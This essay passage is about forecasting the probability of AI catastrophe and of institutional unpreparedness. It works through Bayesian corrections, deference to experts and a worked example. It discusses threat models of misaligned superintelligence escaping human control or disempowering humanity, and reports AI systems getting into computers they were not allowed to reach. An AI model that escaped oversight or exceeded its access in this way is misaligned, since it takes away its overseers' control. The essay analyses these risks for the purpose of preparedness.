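| LeCun, secondhand | Below 0.01% | Existential catastrophe |
| Bentham's Bulldog | 2.6% | Misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, whether or not anyone builds it |

Some of these estimates imply a forecast of unpreparedness, though none is itself such a forecast. Adequate preparedness makes catastrophe unlikely by definition. If the chance of catastrophe in a prepared society is 2%, someone can't be 99% sure of catastrophe without also being about 99% sure of unpreparedness. But someone can be sure there won't be a catastrophe without expecting society to be prepared. LeCun's estimate implies nothing about preparedness, since he may think there is very little to prepare for. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate doesn't depend much on governments either. If he cut the 60% chance of a timely shutdown to zero, his total would rise only to 6.5%.

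People often call all of these numbers "p(doom)", but Sizzltek wiki's *P(doom)* notes that they have different outcomes in mind. Readers of *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"* discussed a more careful version, the chance of doom "if we build superintelligence soon under present conditions using present techniques". One reader objected that developers will be using different techniques by then, and that much of the question is whether those techniques will be safe. The longer wording is still useful here because "present conditions" include how ready institutions are.

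### Allowing for a mistaken argument

Someone with a good argument for 99% should usually be less than 99% confident, because the argument may be wrong. Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out the correction in 2010. If X is the claim and A is "the argument is sound", then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A).

P(X|not A) is the chance that the claim is true if the argument for it fails. Suppose an argument gives a 99% chance of unpreparedness, the forecaster is 85% sure that the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is 40%. The overall probability is 0.99 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15, or about 90%.

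To see how much trust a more extreme forecast needs, rearrange the formula:

P(A) = (overall probability − fallback) / (argument's probability − fallback).

Suppose the argument gives a probability of 99.9% and the fallback is 50%. To be 99% confident overall, the forecaster must be about 98% sure that the argument is sound (0.49/0.499). The next table uses the three base rates of unpreparedness from past cases as fallbacks, and adds a much more pessimistic fallback.

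| Fallback | Trust needed for 99% overall, if the argument gives 99.9% |
|---|---|
| 40% | 98.5% |
| 60% | 97.7% |
| 75% | 96.4% |
| 90% | 90.9% |

An argument for a more extreme probability hardly helps. If a forecaster would fall back to 50% should the argument fail, even an argument that gave 100% would justify a 99% forecast only if they were at least 98% confident in it. Someone who wants to justify 99% would therefore do better to look for mistakes in the argument, or for a second argument that would hold if the first one failed.

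The correction matters even more for tiny probabilities. Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that swallowed the Earth. Others replied that cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years, and one online commenter put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10²⁵. Scott Alexander pointed out in 2010 that someone who is 99% sure of the cosmic ray argument can use it to reduce their estimate by a factor of 100 at most, for example from one in a million to about one in 100 million.

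The cosmic-ray argument turned out to have a gap. Black holes made by cosmic rays might move fast enough to pass through the Earth, while those made by a collider might be slow enough to stay inside it. The physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano had to close the gap with a more complicated argument about white dwarf stars. The collider was safe, but the simple argument alone did not justify that much confidence.

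Tiny probabilities are sometimes justified. If a billion people enter a lottery, each has a one in a billion chance of winning. The organisers may have rigged it, but there's no reason to think they rigged it for any particular player, so allowing for that possibility leaves each player's estimated chance at one in a billion.

### Whether being wrong would be good news

The objection "you might be wrong", often made to people who give a high probability of a bad outcome, is a reason for optimism only if things usually go well when nobody understands the situation. Commercial flights normally land safely, and a crash usually takes several failures at once, so if someone predicts a crash for mistaken reasons, the plane will almost certainly land safely. New software, by contrast, usually fails the first time it runs, and fixing one bug doesn't help if the next one also crashes it. A security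 engineer who thinks a system is insecure won't be reassured to learn that she has misunderstood how it works.

In the formula, this is a disagreement about the fallback. If an argument gives a probability of 99% and the forecaster has 85% trust in it, the overall probability is 86% with a fallback of 10% and 98% with a fallback of 90%.

Both sides tend to choose their fallbacks by intuition. In the discussion under *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities*, two readers offered comparisons that aren't evidence about AI. One imagined an airliner pilot who has lost every control except the throttle. The pilot can't predict how long the flight will last or where it will end, but knows that most of the possible endings are bad. The other reader asked how anyone knows that AI is like that airliner, since a ship that nobody can steer may just float harmlessly.

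Forecasters can at least judge the chance of unpreparedness by how often institutions were unready for earlier dangers. Those rates, 40% to 75%, are rough, but they don't depend on any theory of AI being right.

A pessimist can also estimate the chance of good surprises by listing them. Safety research could advance faster than expected, regulation could give society ten more years, or frightening demonstrations could make developers more careful. Someone who starts at 99% and gives such surprises a 10% chance in total ends up near 90%. This is more useful than general modesty because other people can dispute each item.

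### The case for 99%

People who defend very high estimates point out that 99% isn't extreme in log odds. Moving from 10% to 90% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 81 to 1, and moving from 0.01% to 1% takes about 101 to 1. A reader of *How can one rationally have very high or very low probabilities* concluded that a claim with a very low starting probability is already remarkable at 10%. Moving from 0.01% to 10% takes evidence of about 1,100 to 1, and someone who accepts that much evidence for an AI catastrophe shouldn't find 90% absurd.

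This is correct, but it only shows that 99% is attainable. The forecaster still needs the evidence, and it's easy to overestimate it by counting the same fact several times. Suppose someone starts at a 60% chance of unpreparedness and adds five arguments, each with a ratio of 3 to 1. If the arguments are independent, their ratios multiply to 243 to 1, which justifies 99.7%. If all five depend on the belief that companies are racing one another, their combined ratio may be only 9 to 1, which gives 93%.

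*The statement IABIED is true*, an essay that defends the book's thesis but criticizes the book, makes this mistake. It bases its case for danger on problems that are "diverse, hard, independent" and that people must solve all at once under severe time pressure. But the difficulties of these problems aren't independent, because all the problems would become easier if the time pressure eased.

The supply of arguments may also be biased. Researchers who find the case for AI doom silly usually work on something else, while people who find it convincing may spend years improving it. Anyone who reads everything written on the subject will therefore find more and better arguments on one side, even if the case is weak. This imbalance isn't a sign that the arguments are false, since the same thing happens with theology and most political movements. But a forecaster should treat "I've read all the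 arguments and the pessimists have better answers" as weaker evidence than it sounds.

Another defence of high confidence is that many routes lead to the same result. A government may be unready because it lacks the legal power to act, or because it has the power but no one who can detect the problem. If several such gaps exist, closing one doesn't help much. For catastrophe, though, the routes have to be likely as well as numerous. A reader in the same discussion pointed out that someone can imagine any number of ways for AI to destroy humanity and still give them a tiny total probability.

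Catastrophe also depends on several conditions. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book identifies three questions it leaves open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds the first superhuman system. If catastrophe requires a bad answer to all three, a 99% chance of catastrophe requires the bad answers to have an average probability of about 99.7% each. Only the third question is mainly about preparedness.

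The best argument for high confidence is that people can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the details. A beginner who plays a top chess program can be sure of losing even if they can't predict a single move. In February 2020 some people gave about a 90% chance that COVID-19 would be a disaster, and they were right about the outcome despite getting many of the details wrong. On their website, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Szilard, who could warn in 1939 that atomic bombs were possible but couldn't have known that the first would be ready in six years.

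These examples rested on more than theory. Chess programs had already beaten the best players thousands of times. By February 2020 doctors could see the virus filling hospitals in Wuhan, and epidemiologists knew how earlier outbreaks had spread. Szilard's warning is closer to the AI case, but he warned only that a bomb was possible, which is a much weaker claim than a prediction that everyone would die.

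COVID-19 is a better precedent for confidence about unpreparedness. Four months before the February forecasts, the Global Health Security Index found that no country was fully prepared for a pandemic. Anyone could have relied on that finding without knowing where the next virus would come from or how many people it would kill.

### When ignorance looks like safety

Near-zero estimates have to pass the same tests. LeCun has argued that AI systems won't want to dominate people unless someone builds that wish into them. Suppose there is no chance of catastrophe if his argument is sound, and a 5% chance if it isn't. *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review* (Shariatmadari, 2025) gives 5% as the median answer in a survey of 2,778 AI researchers. To end up at 0.01%, LeCun would have to be 99.8% sure that his argument is sound. It may well be, but 99.8% is hard to defend when many researchers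 who understand the technology as well as he does disagree.

Some people reach a low estimate without arguing that AI is safe. Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* describes people who say the future is completely uncertain and conclude that everything will be fine. His example is the economist Tyler Cowen, who argued that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would do, and nobody can foresee what AI will do. Cowen called existential risk from AI "a distant possibility, just like every other future", and wanted society to "take the plunge".

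Alexander looked for a stronger version of Cowen's argument. Cowen might have meant that disaster is only one of a hundred possible futures, so it has about a 1% chance. Alexander replied with the example of a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Its crew might be scientists, missionaries or traders looking for uranium, but listing more possibilities doesn't make the ship any safer. Alternatively, Cowen might have meant that we should treat the probability of a danger as zero until someone proves the danger is real. Doctors reasoned like this in early 2020, when they reassured people that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between humans, even though nobody had yet done the studies.

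A better argument for Cowen's view is that most new technologies have been worth having. That argument rests on past cases, not on uncertainty, and gives a starting point that other evidence can change. In the pessimistic version of the fallacy, someone argues that because most arrangements of the world's atoms contain no people, an unpredictable future will almost certainly contain none. The same reasoning would have given the wrong answer about every earlier century.

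Poor data can also produce a low probability. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* explains this with satellites. Suppose two satellites will collide if they pass within 10 metres of each other, and the best estimate is that they're heading straight for each other. If that estimate has a typical error of 5 metres, the chance of a collision is about 95%. If the error is 100 metres, the chance falls to 8%, and if it's a kilometre, to less than 1%. Worse tracking lowers the calculated chance of a collision even though the satellites' paths are the same.

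Two people can say a pair of satellites is "99% safe" for very different reasons. One has measured the paths precisely, and the other knows only that collisions are rare. Several readers thought there was no paradox here, because most pairs never collide and someone with no useful data should therefore give a low probability. They are right about the arithmetic, but the second person should still get better data before relying on the number. In the same way, "very unlikely" means more from someone who has studied how AI systems fail than from someone who is only saying that disasters are rare.

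Earlier false alarms are also weaker evidence of safety than they seem. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024) gives the example of a doctor who warns a patient not to take 100 milligrams of an untested drug. The patient takes it and is fine. If the patient keeps raising the dose, a cautious doctor will be wrong several times before being right. Similarly, people warned about earlier AI models that did little harm, but later models are more capable.

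Confident dismissals of new technology have a poor reputation, partly because of famous failures. The *If Anyone Builds It* website cites one from 1903, when the *New York Times* suggested that a working flying machine might take one million to ten million years. The Wright brothers flew about two months later. Famous failures are a biased sample of such predictions, but this one didn't rest on a sound calculation.

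### Thorstad's objection to easy percentages

In *Epistemics (Part 10)*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2025) objects to giving every alarming claim a probability of at least 1% just because near-zero estimates are hard to justify. He describes a "nontrivial probability gambit", in which someone assigns a modest-looking probability to a claim that lacks evidence, then argues that the stakes are so high that even that probability is enough to act on.

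Thorstad mainly argues against longtermism, the view that affecting the far future should be a top priority. One argument for longtermism assumes that the risk of extinction is unusually high now, but will fall within a few centuries to a tiny fraction of today's level and stay there for perhaps a million years. Thorstad thinks this combination is so specific that a probability of 1% may be far too high. He also thinks the case for a large near-term risk from AI needs more evidence than its supporters have given.

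To show how easily people can invent such claims, he imagines a future in which someone ties everybody up and makes them listen to Christmas carols forever. He would happily give this a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Such a small number would be ridiculous as the result of a complicated argument, but he is treating the claim more like a lottery ticket, because there are countless equally detailed futures and at most one can happen.

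The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whom Thorstad criticises, replied in the comments that showing a high-stakes possibility is probably false isn't enough to dismiss it. He said he hadn't been trying to prove the 1%. He also thinks a period of high risk followed by safety is far more believable than endless carols. Another commenter supported this by saying that people generally don't want humanity to die out, so they may well aim for lasting safety.

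Yetter-Chappell is right about the logic. But Thorstad is right that 1% is a strong estimate for a claim with a prior probability near one in a million, since reaching 1% takes evidence that favors the claim by about 10,000 to 1. How much this matters for AI depends on how specific the claim is. "AI will cause human extinction this century" is more specific than "AI will do serious harm", so its prior should be lower. Institutions will be either prepared or unprepared, and both have often happened with earlier dangers, so neither outcome should have a prior near zero.

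### Whether to defer to people who disagree

Unlike most people who are 99% sure of an ordinary fact, such as which city is France's capital, someone who is 99% sure of an AI catastrophe can name several well-informed people who think it probably won't happen. In 2023, for example, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He gave 46% for the broader claim that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI.

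One way to take such people seriously is to average their estimates with one's own. If Yudkowsky's own reasoning made him certain of takeover, he could give Christiano's 22% a weight of only about 0.6% and stay at 99.5%. The limit is even stricter at the low end. If LeCun's own reasoning led him to zero, he could give Christiano's 22% a weight of only about 1 in 2,200 and stay at 0.01%. Bentham's Bulldog noticed the same asymmetry. If someone whose estimate is 1% comes to think there is a 2% chance that the right answer is 30% and an 8% chance that it is zero, their estimate rises to 1.5%, even though they think zero is the more likely correction.

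Averaging forecasts is a sensible protection against one's own mistakes, and group medians have usually beaten typical individuals in forecasting tournaments. But averaging works badly if most of the group hasn't studied the question. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* describes a forum discussion about Amanda Knox, an American student whom Italian courts convicted of murder and later acquitted. Readers put the chance of her guilt at 35% on average, while one participant put it at about 1 in 1,000. Many of the others admitted they hadn't looked closely at the case. Their average mostly reflected this lack of knowledge, so it gave him little reason to change his estimate.

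Shariatmadari reports that in the survey of AI researchers, the median estimate was 9% among people who had thought a lot about the question and 5% among those who had thought little about it. Thinking harder may have made people more worried, or worried people may think about the question more. Either way, most of those who had thought a lot gave estimates far below 99%. Shariatmadari allows that Yudkowsky's number might come from an obsession or from "an especially thorough engagement with the problem".

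Harms says he and his colleagues at MIRI are so pessimistic because they have spent years looking for a solution and haven't found one. He doesn't expect a reader of one short book to become as pessimistic as they are. Failed attempts are evidence, but other researchers have also failed to find a solution and are still far less certain. The pessimists reply that these researchers are counting on help they can't describe. That would explain some optimism, but it's hard to see how anyone could be 99% sure that no help will come.

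Harms also thinks Bentham's Bulldog is too confident by his own standards, since he respects several people whose estimates are much higher than his, including Ord, who gives about 10%. Bentham's Bulldog had already argued against simply deferring to such people in his review of the book. He thought doing so would have worked badly for other existential risks, and that people with high estimates seem to hold unusual views in a number of areas.

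Deference can also make a group's opinions less informative. If everyone reports an average of what others think, later readers will mistake one opinion for many. And if people expect others to move only partway towards them, they have a reason to exaggerate. A forecaster can avoid both problems by reporting two probabilities, one from their own reasoning and one that also accounts for other people's views.

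On preparedness there is little to defer to, because so few people have published a number. A forecaster has to work mostly from reasons.

### A worked example

The first step is to state a claim narrow enough to check, such as "institutions today are not adequately prepared for a superintelligence that escapes human control." This claim excludes engineered viruses and coups, and it applies only to December 2026.

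The forecaster next takes a starting point from the stricter count of past responses, which gave a 60% chance of unpreparedness, or odds of 1.5 to 1. The forecaster then lists evidence that the choice of cases doesn't already reflect and assigns each item a ratio. The ratios here are illustrative, because nobody has measured them.

| Evidence | How much likelier if society is unprepared |
|---|---|
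| No government is known to have tested a way to find and shut down an AI system that resists | 10 to 1 |
| AI systems at several companies got into computers they weren't supposed to reach | 3 to 1 |
| Company leaders want controls that nobody has yet put in force | 2 to 1 |

The first item has the largest ratio because a prepared society would almost certainly have such a capability, though a government could be keeping one secret. The third gets only 2 to 1 because the leaders were partly reacting to the incidents in the second. The ratios multiply to 60 to 1. Multiplying the starting odds of 1.5 to 1 by 60 gives 90 to 1, or a probability of 98.9%.

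Guessed ratios can make weak evidence look strong. *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning* criticises an analysis of the origins of COVID-19 by the company Rootclaim. The analysis's strongest evidence depended on a guess that laboratory researchers would insert a piece of genetic code in a certain way 10% of the time. The true figure could have been 0.1%, which would have made the evidence 100 times weaker. So the forecaster should check how the result changes if the 10 to 1 ratio should be 3 to 1. It falls only from 98.9% to 96.4%.

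The forecaster must then allow for a mistake in the whole approach. If they have 95% trust in the argument and would estimate 60% without it, their forecast falls from 98.9% to about 97%. To justify 99%, they could look for stronger evidence or choose a narrower claim. For example, anyone can be more than 99% sure that Congress hasn't passed a law on containing AI models, because they can look it up. But they would need a further argument to conclude from this that society is inadequately prepared.

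Forecasts about a future date are less certain, because institutions could improve before then. The three successes in the strict count, on the spread of nuclear weapons, the ozone layer and the year-2000 bug, took between nine and more than 20 years from warning to response. That suggests a chance of, say, 20% that society closes the gap within five years, and perhaps 40% within 20. These percentages have to allow for AI becoming more capable, which widens the gap. The chance that society is unprepared is then 78% for 2031 (0.97 × 0.8) and 58% for 2046 (0.97 × 0.6).

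A forecast of whether society will be prepared when superintelligence arrives also depends on when it arrives, and Yudkowsky and Soares consider the timing a hard call. According to their website, the Metaculus community in 2021 expected the first "truly general AI" in 2049. A year later it expected 2037, and a year after that 2033. Someone who thinks superintelligence is equally likely to arrive in 2031 or 2046 should give a 68% chance that society will be unprepared when it does.

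Forecasting catastrophe requires still more assumptions. Suppose superintelligence arrives in 2031, and the chance of catastrophe is 25% if society is unprepared and 2% if it is prepared. The overall chance is then about 20%. If the chance that anyone builds superintelligence by 2031 is only 50%, the chance of such a catastrophe by then is about 10%.

| Claim | Illustrative probability |
|---|---|
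| Unprepared today | 97% |
| Unprepared in 2031 | 78% |
| Unprepared in 2046 | 58% |
| Catastrophe, if superintelligence arrives in 2031 | 20% |
| Catastrophe, if there is a 50% chance that it arrives by 2031 | 10% |

The 25% is the weakest number in the calculation, because nobody can check it the way they can check a government's powers. If it were 5%, the chance of catastrophe if transformative AI arrived in 2031 would be about 4%, and if it were 80%, about 63%. *Success without dignity*, an essay on how humanity might avoid an AI takeover, argues that "Luck could be enough" should be the strong default. Anyone who accepts that will choose a low number here, even if they think society is very unprepared.

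The probability someone chooses also affects how useful extra work looks. A project that adds 0.5 to the log odds of survival would raise a 50% chance of survival to 62%, but a 1% chance to only 1.6%. Someone who is 99% sure of doom will therefore see little point in modest improvements and may favour only drastic measures, such as a worldwide ban. People don't need to be that sure to want strong precautions, as *The statement IABIED is true* points out, but they do need some idea of the chance of survival to judge how much a project would help.

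Finally, the forecaster should say in advance what would change the probability. Suppose a government ran an unannounced exercise, and its officials found a simulated escaped model and shut it down within hours. If this were three times as likely in a society on course to be prepared by 2031 as in one that was not, the chance of unpreparedness that year would fall from 78% to 54%. A working system for the United States and China to check each other's data centres might be equally strong evidence of preparedness. If a real AI system instead escaped and ran for weeks before anyone noticed, and this were twice as likely in a society on course to be unprepared, the chance would rise from 78% to 87%.
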